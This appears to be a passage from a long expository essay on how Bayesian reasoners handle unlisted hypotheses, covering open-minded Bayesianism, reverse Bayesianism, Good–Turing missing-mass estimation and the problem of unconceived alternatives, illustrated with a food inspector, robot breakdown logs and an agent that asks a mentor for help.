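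The inspector's case shows why that proviso matters. As long as she trusts her strips, it makes no difference whether she records "five positive tests" or "five infected dishes". Once she doubts them, only the first is still a fact. If she had defined her possible observations as infected and uninfected dishes, she would already have assumed that the strips worked. Wenmackers and Romeijn conclude that raw data should be "sacrosanct". They acknowledge that their scheme does not deal explicitly with changes in the set of possible observations, which they consider more radical than changes of theory.

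### The food inspector's third hypothesis

They designed this framework, which they call open-minded Bayesianism, to address a puzzle that Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Scientists often count facts they already knew as support for a new theory. But a Bayesian who has already updated on a fact is certain of it, so updating on it again changes nothing. The inspector has this problem because she had all five positive results before she thought of contaminated strips.

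In the vocal version of open-minded Bayesianism, she writes the catch-all's prior τ and its likelihood x into her formulas as symbols without values. If she considers the two kitchen hypotheses equally probable, each has a prior of (1 − τ)/2. After the five tests, the posterior probability that the kitchen is unclean is

P(unclean | E) = [(1 − τ)/2 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁴] / [τx + (1 − τ) × 1.6 × 10⁻⁴]

The posterior for the clean kitchen has the same prior and denominator as the one for the unclean kitchen, so τ and x cancel from their ratio, which is still about 3.2 million. But each posterior on its own still depends on τ and x. Suppose τ is 1%, so the unclean kitchen has a prior of 49.5%. The five positive tests raise that probability to 99.99% if x is one in a million, but lower it to 1.6% if x is 1. Without a value for x, the inspector can't say whether her evidence counts for or against an unclean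 kitchen.

She then thinks of the strips and shaves the new hypothesis off the catch-all. The old share τ splits into a prior for contaminated strips and a remainder, τ′:

τ = P(strips) + τ′

She assigns this prior retroactively, as if she had thought of the strips before the tests. Since contaminated strips make five positives certain, the comparison with the better of the old hypotheses is

P(strips | E) / P(unclean | E) = [P(strips) / P(unclean)] × [1 / (3.2 × 10⁻⁴)]

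With equal priors, the result is 3,125 to 1. Again, the calculation uses neither the prior nor the likelihood of the remaining catch-all. The old evidence now supports the new hypothesis and counts heavily against the unclean kitchen, which had seemed almost certain when the clean kitchen was the only alternative. The ratio between the two old hypotheses stays at 3.2 million, though some philosophers dispute that it must.

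However, the equal priors restrict τ. The strips' prior has to come out of the catch-all, so it must be smaller than τ. It can equal the unclean kitchen's prior of (1 − τ)/2 only if τ is more than one third. With τ at 0.4, for example, all three hypotheses can have a prior of 0.3, which leaves 0.1 for the new catch-all. With τ at 1%, the strips have a prior below 1% against 49.5% for the unclean kitchen, and the final odds in their favor are at most 63 to 1. So although τ cancels from the formula, the figure of 3,125 requires a catch-all far larger than the "rather improbable" one Savage had in mind.

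The silent version drops the symbols. The inspector makes every probability conditional on the truth being on her list, as Lindley did, and concludes that if one of her two hypotheses is true, the kitchen is almost certainly unclean. When she adds the strips, she switches to probabilities conditional on the longer list. She has to give the new hypothesis a probability, and then scales the old ones down to make room. If she gives the strips 50%, the probability of an unclean kitchen falls to about 50%, and if she gives them 90%, it falls to about 10%. The retroactive calculation with equal priors would give the strips 99.97%, but the silent version doesn't require that calculation. Wenmackers and Romeijn object that this leaves so much freedom that the old evidence may have no effect.

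They therefore recommend a hybrid, in which the inspector reasons silently as long as her list of hypotheses stays the same. When she adds a hypothesis, she switches to the vocal version, gives the new hypothesis a retroactive prior, works out how probable it makes the old evidence, and rescales the other probabilities. Once she is satisfied that the list includes everything relevant to her present evidence, she returns to the silent version. They compare the silent periods to what Thomas Kuhn called normal science and the vocal ones to revolutions.

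This is a good account of what to do with a new hypothesis once someone has thought of it. Wenmackers and Romeijn anticipate the objection that a reasoner must at some point commit to unconditional beliefs. They concede that their framework supplies only conditional ones, and they accept this limitation to leave room for new theories.

### Why the share cannot serve as a trigger

Leaving τ without a value is also their answer to Earman's first worry. They allow that we may imagine τ as extremely close to 1, and closer the humbler we are, so the probability reserved for new hypotheses need never run out. They add that the worry returns if anyone assigns τ a specific value.

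An agent that acts when the catch-all's share passes 50% needs the value this approach leaves out. Depending on τ and x, the share after five positive tests can be any number between zero and one. Without those values, the agent can't tell whether the share has crossed the threshold, or even whether it has gone up or down. If the agent follows the advice about humility and imagines τ close to one, the share is over the threshold before the first dish arrives.

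Fixing τ and leaving only x open would restore a trigger, but it would also bring back the false alarm with the fair coin. With τ at 1%, the catch-all's share after the five tests could be anything from almost zero to 98%, and a cautious agent could ask for help whenever the upper end of the range passed 50%. Under that rule, an agent whose only explicit hypothesis is that the coin is fair would ask for help after seven tosses, whatever the results.

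Wenmackers and Romeijn come closest to a trigger when they suggest, as further research, a catch-all whose prior is infinitesimal, meaning smaller than any ordinary positive number. A reasoner could then be practically certain of the listed hypotheses without being dogmatic about them. If strongly disconfirming evidence made the marginal likelihood of the list comparably small, the catch-all would no longer be negligible. Comparing the list's likelihood with the catch-all's prior makes sense only if x is not tiny as well, so the proposal relies on an assumption about the quantity that Salmon called intractable.

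They leave the decision to look for a new hypothesis outside their model, but suggest it might rest on a statistical score for comparing models or on a record of how well the reasoner has been predicting. They say people typically make this decision when the data were very improbable under every listed hypothesis and more probable data had seemed possible beforehand. The inspector's results fit this description. In an unclean kitchen, five negative tests have a probability of about 33%, roughly a thousand times that of five positives. The second condition also prevents the false alarm with the fair coin, because every sequence of 20 tosses has the same probability if the coin is fair. For the same reason, 20 heads in a row would not prompt a search for a new hypothesis.

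## Taking in new hypotheses once they are proposed

Suppose a colleague of the food inspector is the first to suggest that the test strips are contaminated. An agent that asks a mentor for help may get similar suggestions, each of which turns part of the catch-all into an explicit hypothesis. The agent then has to decide how probable the new hypothesis is and whether and how to change the probabilities of its existing ones.

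### Keeping the old ratios

The usual rule keeps the old hypotheses in the same proportions. If the newcomer gets probability p, the agent multiplies the probability of every old hypothesis by 1 − p. For any two old hypotheses A and B,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

where P⁺ is the probability after the newcomer arrives. Wenmackers and Romeijn adopt this rule, and *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025), which credits the idea to Lindley, presents it as simple coherence. That is right as long as the priors of A and B stay in proportion. The open question is whether a newcomer can give the agent a reason to revise those priors.

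Economists have derived the same rule from assumptions about choice. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) describes a decision maker who knows of certain acts and certain consequences. A state of the world specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences make four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead would split each of the four states in two. The paper uses Columbus as an example of someone unaware of a consequence. He could have listed reaching India, turning back or sinking as possible outcomes of his voyage, but not finding a new continent.

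Karni and Vierø's new axiom is that a person's ranking of lotteries with known odds does not change as awareness grows. Together with their other axioms, it implies that adding new states shrinks the probabilities of the old ones by the same factor. This is conditioning in reverse, since a Bayesian who rules out some states scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. The rule does not determine how much probability the new states should get. Karni and Vierø (2016) later added the decision maker's beliefs about how likely an unknown consequence is to turn up, which is the economists' version of a catch-all share.

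### Two cases with the same form

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives two cases in which the rule goes wrong. In the first, you are a guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give the landlord 0.5 and Bob 0.5. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so "a tenant is singing" also has a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If every old ratio has to stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, so the other tenant gets a probability of 0. The sensible response is to keep Bob and the landlord equally probable and let the probability of "a tenant" rise, for example by giving 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant.

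A restricted rule allows this. It keeps the ratio of two old possibilities fixed only if the new one has no bearing on the comparison between them, for instance because it excludes both. But Mahtani's second case is a counterexample to the restricted rule. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and "lion" 0.5 each. You then realize that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Stonehenge excludes both heads and the lion, so the restricted rule keeps their probabilities equal. Giving Stonehenge 0.2 would again leave 0.4 for each, which makes tails 60% likely on a coin you know to be fair. Heads should stay at 0.5, and the lion should fall to 0.3. The two cases have the same form but need different answers, so Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction can fix the rule.

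Both answers follow, however, if you apply the rule to explicit hypotheses instead of outcomes. For the coin, the old hypothesis is a fair coin with a lion on the reverse, and the new one is a fair coin with Stonehenge on the reverse. If the new hypothesis gets a probability of 0.4, then Stonehenge has a probability of 0.2, the lion 0.3 and heads 0.5. For the shower, the old hypothesis is a household of two and the new one is a household of three, with each resident equally likely to be singing. If the new hypothesis gets 0.6, the probability that the other tenant is singing is 0.2, and the landlord and Bob have 0.4 each. The cases differ in what their hypotheses predict, which a list of outcomes omits.

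The inspector's ratio of 3.2 million in favor of an unclean kitchen compares two hypotheses that both assume the strips work. If contaminated strips are equally likely in clean and unclean kitchens, accepting contamination as the explanation returns the probability of a clean kitchen to about one half, although the ratio between her two original hypotheses does not change.

A case from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* is harder to handle this way. You think tonight's film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. It is in a foreign language, and you notice for the first time that films differ in how difficult their language is. You already knew that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. Suppose you give easy language a probability of 0.8, and think 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones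 are thrillers. The probability of a thriller then rises from 0.5 to 0.62. The new distinction has made an old fact relevant to the old hypotheses, although nothing has come out of the catch-all.

### What defenders of the rule reply

One reply is that you should have considered the owner from the start, so you are only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you could not have drawn the inference before you noticed the distinction. Defenders can also split the episode into two steps, a growth of awareness that preserves the ratios and ordinary learning that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be an odd event with nothing to prompt it. Their objection is fair when a thought simply occurs to someone, but weaker when a mentor supplies it. A mentor who says that the strips may be contaminated both names a possibility and gives some evidence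 for it, and an agent can deal with the two separately.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead divides the process into two stages. The agent first revises its account of the possibilities, then extends its probabilities to cover them. A rule such as reverse Bayesianism applies only to the second stage, and Roussos takes Mahtani's cases to show that the first stage needs a theory too. Replacing outcomes with hypotheses in the coin and shower cases belongs to the first stage.

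Mahtani thinks you had attitudes toward the other tenant and Stonehenge before you consciously considered them. You would be astonished to discover another tenant in a small flat you had visited for years, but hardly surprised to find one in communal lodgings on your first visit. If those attitudes are probabilities, you already had something like a catch-all share, and it matters whether that share was included in the probability of a hypothesis you had already considered. In the coin case it was part of the probability of tails, while in the flat case it was separate from the probabilities of Bob and the landlord.

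de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesians can treat all growth of awareness like this. Their space of possibilities always includes a catch-all, and a new hypothesis merely divides it. de Canson rejects the common argument that catch-alls are unusable because nobody can rationally assign them a probability.

Maher (1995), in *Probabilities for new theories*, concluded that Bayesian theory can accommodate theories nobody has entertained before. As Steele and Stefánsson describe his method, the agent assigns a positive probability to a placeholder for each theory not yet formulated. Maher allows the probabilities of existing theories to change when a new one is proposed. Steele and Stefánsson object that placeholders restrict in advance what the agent can become aware of. They also doubt that a catch-all makes sense to an agent that cannot survey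 the complete set of possibilities, since the catch-all is what remains of that set once the known hypotheses are removed. Wenmackers and Romeijn specify a complete set, but only for a fixed range of observations.

Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, considers an agent that is unsure of its prior and acts on whichever prior it thinks most probable. Suppose it has 99% confidence in a prior that gives some claim even odds, and 1% in a rival prior that gives the claim odds of two to one. When a new possibility comes up, the agent has to extend each prior to cover it. If it divides the 99% evenly among a hundred extensions of the first prior, each gets 0.99%, so a single extension of the rival with the full 1% is now the most probable. The agent acts on that one, and its odds change from even to two to one, although each extension preserves the ratios of its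 own prior. This happens only because the agent acts on a single prior, and its odds would not change if it averaged over all of them.

Others have narrowed or loosened the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery eliminate states that the decision maker had thought possible. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) applies the rule only to possibilities that the listener cannot rule out, because someone who reveals a new possibility may do so strategically. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, finds that the standard arguments for Bayesian updating agree about new evidence but support different rules for new possibilities. Keeping the ratios is a reasonable default for an agent whose hypotheses exclude one another, provided the agent can drop it when a new hypothesis changes what its existing knowledge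 supports.

### Merging with the truth

Whatever rule an agent uses, it should predict well once somebody has told it the right hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, examined whether the proposals of Wenmackers and Romeijn guarantee this. Their data are an endless string of zeros and ones, and H\* is the true hypothesis about how the string arises. An agent strongly merges with the truth if, with probability one,

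the largest value of |P(A | E) − H\*(A | E)| over all future events A

shrinks to zero as the observed data E accumulate. Weak merging requires this only for the next outcome.

A standard Bayesian with the truth on its list strongly merges with it. If the truth has a prior of a, then the agent's probability for any data is at least a times the true one:

P(E) ≥ a × H\*(E)

P(E) is also the product of the agent's successive predictions. If those predictions kept differing noticeably from the true probabilities, P(E) would become an ever smaller fraction of H\*(E). That fraction cannot fall below a, so the differences must shrink toward zero.

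The guarantee holds for any finite number of new hypotheses, because after the last one arrives, the agent is a standard Bayesian with a fixed list that includes the truth. But the agent cannot know that it has heard the last proposal, and a mentor who has supplied the right answer may not know to stop.

With an endless stream of proposals, the guarantee can fail. Suppose that ones come up 90% of the time and the true hypothesis is already on the list. Again and again, someone proposes a hypothesis on which the next outcome is certain to be a zero. The silent version of open-minded Bayesianism lets the agent choose any probability for a newcomer, and it gives each of these 0.15. If the true hypothesis has the remaining 0.85, the agent's probability for a zero is

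0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.235

when it should be 0.1. The next outcome will probably be a one and refute the newcomer, but another newcomer later takes its place. As long as the newcomers keep getting more than a tenth by some fixed margin, they alone push the forecast above 0.1, whatever the rest of the list predicts. The agent has the truth on its list and never settles on the right forecast.

### Hypotheses fitted to past data

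The agent could try to protect itself by giving each new hypothesis a small prior and updating on the old data. This works against hypotheses that fit badly. If a new hypothesis makes the past data one third as probable as the existing list does, it needs a prior of at least 1/4 to reach a posterior of 1/10. But people usually propose hypotheses after seeing the data, and can tailor them to fit. In the extreme case, a new hypothesis implies that the past outcomes had to be exactly what they were, as Barnard's rival does, and predicts that the next outcome will be a zero.

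Such a newcomer gives the past data a probability of one. After ten outcomes, nine of them ones, the true hypothesis gives the exact sequence a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. A newcomer with a prior of 1/200 then has a posterior of

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.039) ≈ 0.11

which is already more than a tenth. More data make the problem worse, because the true hypothesis gives longer exact sequences ever smaller probabilities while the tailored one still gives them a probability of one. After 100 outcomes in the same proportions, a prior of one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) would be enough.

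Taking the priors of new hypotheses out of a limited catch-all does not solve this. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent starts with 99% on that hypothesis and 1% on a catch-all. The first new hypothesis gets half of the 1%, the second a quarter and so on, so the tenth has a prior of about one in 100,000. Each new hypothesis fits all the past tosses perfectly, gives heads a 90% chance on the next toss and treats later tosses as fair. If the tenth arrives 20 tosses after the ninth, every older hypothesis gives those 20 tosses a probability below two in a million. The tenth's posterior is therefore above 80%, and the agent's probability of heads on the next toss is above 75%. The twentieth distorts the forecast as much if it arrives 30 tosses after the nineteenth, a gap only ten tosses longer.

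Earman feared that hypotheses proposed late would have too little probability to compete, but Sterkenburg and de Heide think the greater danger is repeatedly giving new hypotheses too much.

The true hypothesis keeps its prior throughout, so the inequality P(E) ≥ a × H\*(E) still holds for the probability that the agent's current list gives to the past data in retrospect. The product of the predictions the agent actually made has no such lower limit, because the agent made them with shorter lists, which did not yet include the hypotheses that people later fitted to the data. When one of these hypotheses is added, it gets credit for predictions that nobody made at the time.

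### The forward-looking repair

Sterkenburg and de Heide give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting past data. They set its likelihood on those data equal to the product of the probabilities the agent had assigned to each past outcome. They borrow this method from research on combining forecasts from experts who sometimes abstain. The new hypothesis's posterior when it is introduced then equals its prior, which still has to come out of the catch-all's limited share. In the example with ten outcomes, the tailored hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5% instead of 11%.

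This restores the lower limit on the agent's real predictions. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that once the truth is on the list, the agent's forecast of the next outcome converges to the true probability with probability one, however many false hypotheses are added later. They conjecture but do not prove that the agent also strongly merges with the truth. The result requires the catch-all's prior share to have a definite value, because an unspecified share would not limit the prior probability given to new hypotheses. The value need not be a good estimate of the probability that the list is incomplete.

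The drawback of this repair is that old data can no longer confirm a new theory. In the inspector's retroactive calculation with equal priors, contaminated strips were 3,125 times as probable as an unclean kitchen. Under the repair, the strips get the likelihood of her own earlier predictions, 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is half that of the unclean kitchen, so they come out half as probable as the explanation they should have replaced. If she had reserved only 1% for the catch-all, the strips would enter with a probability of less than 1%, and she would need at least three more positive tests before they became the more probable explanation.

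One argument for disregarding the earlier data is that someone who proposes a hypothesis because of certain data has already used them in choosing it, so counting them as evidence would use them twice. That is a good reason to give no credit to a hypothesis tailored to past data. But the repair is too harsh on the hypothesis that the strips were contaminated, an ordinary possibility that the inspector could have listed before she ordered. If she had, all five tests would have counted. The repair treats both kinds of hypothesis alike because it considers only when a hypothesis was proposed. An agent that can run more tests loses a little time as a result, but one that has to act at once may give too little weight to a correct answer from its mentor.

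The repair also leaves the agent with no signal for when to look for new hypotheses. If every hypothesis that comes out of the catch-all must enter with the likelihood of the agent's own predictions, the consistent choice for the catch-all's stand-in likelihood x is the list's marginal likelihood m. The Bayes factor x/m is then one, and the catch-all's share stays at τ however badly the list predicts. Sterkenburg and de Heide do not model the decision to look for new hypotheses, but they suggest that a separate test of how well the current list fits the data might govern it.

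## Estimating the share from past surprises

Sterkenburg and de Heide's proposed repair needs a definite prior share for the catch-all, but their proof works with any positive value. An agent that asks for help when the catch-all's share passes 50% needs a prior share that is roughly right. This could be estimated from a record of how often something new has turned up before.

### Counting the kinds seen once

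The standard method comes from wartime codebreaking. As McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, users of the German navy's Enigma machine picked a three-letter sequence from a book that listed all such sequences in random order. The book tended to open at the same places, so they often picked one that had been used before. Alan Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current sequence had already been recorded. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953, with Turing's permission.

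The missing mass is the total probability of the kinds of outcome that have not yet occurred. Suppose a company has a log of 1,000 incidents in which its robots broke down, and has found the cause of each. Eighty of the causes appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of one-off kinds divided by the number of observations:

N₁ / n = 80 / 1,000 = 8%

So the next incident has about an 8% chance of having a cause that is not in the log.

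The last incident in the log shows why this works. Its cause was new if no earlier incident shared it, which means that the incident is a one-off, with a cause that appears only once in the log. If the order of the incidents is random, each of the 1,000 was equally likely to come last. The chance that the last one had a new cause is therefore the proportion of one-offs.

The algebra gives the same answer. Let p be the probability of a particular cause. The chance that it is absent from n independent incidents is (1 − p)ⁿ, so, adding over all causes,

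expected missing mass after n incidents = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that the cause appears exactly once is n × p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, since any of the n incidents could be the one. Adding over all causes and dividing by n gives

expected value of N₁ / n = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 incidents. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, derives the same identity. McAllester and Schapire prove that being one observation behind biases the estimate by at most 1/n, here a tenth of a percentage point.

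The missing mass can serve as the catch-all's prior share when the hypotheses are causes like these. If the company's explicit hypotheses about the next incident are the causes in its log, "none of these" has a prior of about 8%. If its engineers also list causes they have thought of but never seen, 8% is too high. But a list of hypotheses can be wrong even when nothing new happens. Yang and Zhu's fair coin lands heads many times and tails many times, so its missing mass is zero even though both of the reasoner's hypotheses are false. The record also doesn't supply the catch-all's likelihood, so an agent that takes its τ from a log still needs a stand-in likelihood to update it.

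### The Chinese restaurant process

Bayesian statisticians have their own model for the arrival of new kinds, the Chinese restaurant process. Customers enter a restaurant with an unlimited number of tables. Each one joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or else starts a new table. After n customers, the probability that the next one starts a new table is

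α / (n + α)

where α is a positive number that the statistician chooses. Here the customers are incidents and the tables are causes. With α = 10, the 1,001st incident has a new cause with probability 10/1,010, or about 1%. Good–Turing gives eight times that.

The two figures disagree because the restaurant formula depends on the log only through its length. With α fixed at 10, it gives 1% whether the log contains 80 one-off causes or none. The choice of α expresses an opinion about how varied the causes are, and this log contradicts it. Under the process, the expected number of one-off kinds is

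αn / (n + α − 1)

which is about 10 when α is 10, and a log with 80 would be practically impossible. An α of about 87 would make 80 the expected number. The probability of a new cause is then 87/1,087, or 8%, and the disagreement disappears.

It can return if the statistician fits α by maximum likelihood, the usual method, because that calculation uses the number of distinct causes but not the number of one-offs. With α at 87, a log of 1,000 incidents should contain about 220 causes. If it contains only 100, of which 80 are one-offs, the best-fitting α is about 27.5, which gives a new cause a probability of 2.7%. No value of α makes both counts likely, so the process is a bad model of this log. Good–Turing's estimate of 8% is safer because it doesn't assume any particular pattern of common and rare causes.

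The restaurant process has one advantage over the Good–Turing estimate, since it always leaves some probability for a new kind of cause. The Good–Turing estimate is zero if every cause in the log appears at least twice, which violates Cromwell's rule. It is also 100% after a single observation.

But a restaurant process with a fixed α could not trigger a call for help. After the next incident, the probability of a new cause falls from 10/1,010 to 10/1,011, even if that incident had a new cause, and it would keep falling even if every later incident did too. The Good–Turing estimate at least rises after a surprise; one more would bring it to 81/1,001, or 8.1%.

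### How far wrong the estimate can be

The derivation assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which may not be true of robot breakdowns. A bad batch of batteries could cause five breakdowns in a week. A cause that was new that week would then no longer count as a one-off, and the estimate would be too low. If the company moves its robots from warehouses to hospitals, the old log will be of little use for predicting what goes wrong there.

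The company can check this assumption as new incidents come in. If 8% is right and conditions have not changed, causes missing from the first 1,000 incidents should account for about 8 of the next 100. The probability of them accounting for 25 or more would be below one in a million, so a count that high would mean something has probably changed. An agent could use a similar check as a trigger, but many surprises would have to occur before it fired.

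The estimate also depends on how the observations are sorted into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups pieces of text by their form, so two paraphrases count as different kinds. This inflates the number of one-offs, so the paper treats its estimates of missing mass as upper bounds. If the robot company recorded the serial number of each broken part as the cause, every cause would be a one-off and the estimate would be 100%. Recording only "electrical" or "mechanical" would bring the estimate down to zero.

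Even with independent draws and sensible categories, 1,000 observations guarantee surprisingly little. McAllester and Schapire prove that, whatever the distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ

missing mass ≤ N₁/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / n)

For 1,000 incidents and a δ of 5%, the second term is 0.29, so the company can be 95% sure only that the missing mass is below 37%. It would need about 850,000 incidents to reduce the second term to one percentage point.

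Typical errors are much smaller than that. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that the estimator's mean squared error, for the least favorable distribution, is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. With 1,000 incidents, this is an error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 8% from 1% but not one in a thousand from one in a million. A designer needs to make the second distinction if new kinds of event are rare but disastrous. A better formula won't solve this problem in general. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator of the missing mass is consistent in the relative sense, which requires the ratio of the estimate to the truth to approach one.

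*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea beyond situations a machine-learning system has never seen to those it has seen too few times to handle reliably, and relates the result to when the system should abstain. Including rarely seen situations suits a trigger better, because an agent that has seen something once may still not know what to do about it.

### An "everything else" answer for language models

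Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, apply missing mass to language models. They ask a model the same question repeatedly and use a second model to group answers that mean the same thing. They aim to build a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Sometimes the model never produces the correct answer, so they allow the set to include a catch-all item, "Everything Else", which stands for all the answers the model has not given.

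Including "Everything Else" guarantees that a set covers the truth but makes it nearly useless, so the method is designed to include it rarely. Each answer the model has given gets a score of one minus its estimated probability, while "Everything Else" gets two minus the estimated missing mass. The set includes every item whose score is below a threshold, so answers already given come in first, and "Everything Else" follows where the missing mass is high. Querying stops when one more answer is expected to reduce the missing mass too little to justify asking for it. The expected reduction is about 2N₂/n², where N₂ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly twice.

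On 300 arithmetic word problems, with a target of 95%, "Everything Else" appeared in 16% of the sets. Two earlier methods, which Noorani and colleagues adapted to allow this item, included it in 70% and 61% of their sets with the same average number of queries. All three methods came close to the target.

However, the missing mass here measures how likely the model is to give a new answer, not how likely the correct answer is to be missing. A model that gives the same wrong answer twenty times has no one-off answers, so its estimated missing mass is zero. The 95% guarantee still holds because Noorani and colleagues set the threshold using questions whose correct answers they know. If the model is often confidently wrong on those, the threshold rises until "Everything Else" appears more often. The guarantee is an average over questions of the same sort, and an agent in unfamiliar surroundings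 has no solved questions of that sort to calibrate on.

Facts that appear only once in a model's training data give some indication of its errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The birthdays that appear once serve as a proxy for those missing from the data.

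### Whether theories can be counted like species

Counting works well for items that someone can tell apart. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models to name theorems, and counted two names as the same theorem if they led to the same web page. ChatGPT-4o named 702 distinct theorems, and the researchers used a refined version of Good–Turing to estimate that it could name 1,189 in total. When they also accepted lemmas, laws, conjectures and similar items, the figures rose to 974 and 2,410. Scientific theories have no comparable reference work for matching names, and it is much less clear what would count as a repeat.

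The philosopher Kyle Stanford nevertheless argues from the historical record that today's scientists are probably failing to think of serious alternatives to their theories. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006) and a book of the same year, he points out that earlier scientists repeatedly missed such alternatives, including some that later scientists accepted. He objects to eliminating every rival but one and believing what is left, because this is reliable only if the truth was among the candidates.

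One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, pangenesis. Darwin supposed that the parts of a parent's body give off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and produce similar parts in the offspring. On this view, the parent's features cause the offspring's. Ruhmkorff (2011) writes in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* that Stanford faults Darwin for never considering a common cause, in which both sets of features come from material passed down the generations. Francis Galton and August Weismann, who worked on heredity after Darwin, each missed other possibilities that biologists now accept.

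In the main reply, Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith argue that these are failures of individuals. Stanford's detailed cases cover three men and about 25 years, when the scientific community was small. Other scientists soon thought of what the three had missed. A larger community with more time might exhaust the serious alternatives even if no single member could.

Stanford answers that there may be too many alternatives for any community to exhaust. Ruhmkorff objects that Stanford's cases don't show this. They are successive theories of the same phenomenon, so at most one of them could have survived, and the effective sample size is one. The sample also contains only failures, because nobody can certify that a current theory has no unconceived rivals. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are without ever being able to say that a place has none. If each field has only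 a few plausible theories, past failures would be encouraging, since scientists would have fewer mistakes left to make.

The Good–Turing estimate has the same problem. If each theory of heredity counts as a new kind, every kind in the record appears only once and the estimate is 100%, as it is after a single observation of anything. It would have been 100% whether biologists had two theories left to discover or two thousand. Ruhmkorff concedes that this problem doesn't give scientists a reason to think unconceived alternatives are unlikely. It leaves no estimate, high or low, of the catch-all's share for a fundamental theory.

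### When a search finds no rival

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, instead use failed searches for alternatives as evidence. If capable scientists have searched hard for an alternative to a theory and found none, perhaps there are few to find, which would make the theory more likely to be right. Richard Dawid has used this reasoning to defend string theory, which physicists cannot yet test directly.

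The argument puts a prior on the number of alternatives, much as the open-universe models in the next section put one on the number of unknown objects. It assumes that the more alternatives there are, the less likely the theory is to be correct and the less likely a search is to find none. Once the number is known, the failed search must provide no further evidence about the theory. The prior must also allow for the possibility that the number is small. Dawid and colleagues assumed that the number of alternatives is independent of how hard the scientific problem is, but *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general theorem without that assumption.

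Under these assumptions, a failed search always raises the theory's probability, but the amount varies widely. Suppose the theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or ten, and that each of the ten would be as likely to be correct as the theory. The theory then starts at 55%. If scientists would miss all ten only 20% of the time, a failed search raises it to 85%, and the catch-all falls from 45% to 15%. If the problem is so hard that they would miss all ten 90% of the time, the theory rises only to 57%. An agent that cannot invent hypotheses would miss them every time, so its failure to think of an alternative is no evidence for the theory.

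The prior matters as much as the search. If the chance that there are no alternatives is 1% instead of 50%, the theory starts at 10% and the better search takes it only to 13%. In *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019), Tushar Menon holds that the argument has a significant effect only with implausibly tuned priors. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the necessary priors are reasonable in a research field with a record of success. The argument then depends heavily on the field's track record, and Stanford and his critics disagree about how hard such records are to interpret.

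### How people judge "all other causes"

Where there is no usable record, a designer might ask an expert for the share. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well this works. They showed experienced car mechanics a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that won't start and divided them among the branches. Another group of mechanics did the same with a diagram that left out three branches.

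The cases from the omitted branches should have moved to "all other problems". Mechanics who saw the full diagram assigned about 44% of cases to those branches and "all other problems" combined, while mechanics who saw the short diagram assigned about 22% to "all other problems". They gave the unlisted causes about half the weight, even though they knew that cars have ignitions. People who weren't mechanics did worse. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that knowledge of the subject reduces this bias without removing it.

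The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explain the effect in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A description that lists specific possibilities generally gets a higher probability than one that leaves them implicit, as "none of the above" does. This is partly because the list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and partly because it draws attention to those they already had in mind.

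Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same thing among 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last an average of 50%. The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, and gave gastroenteritis an average of 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

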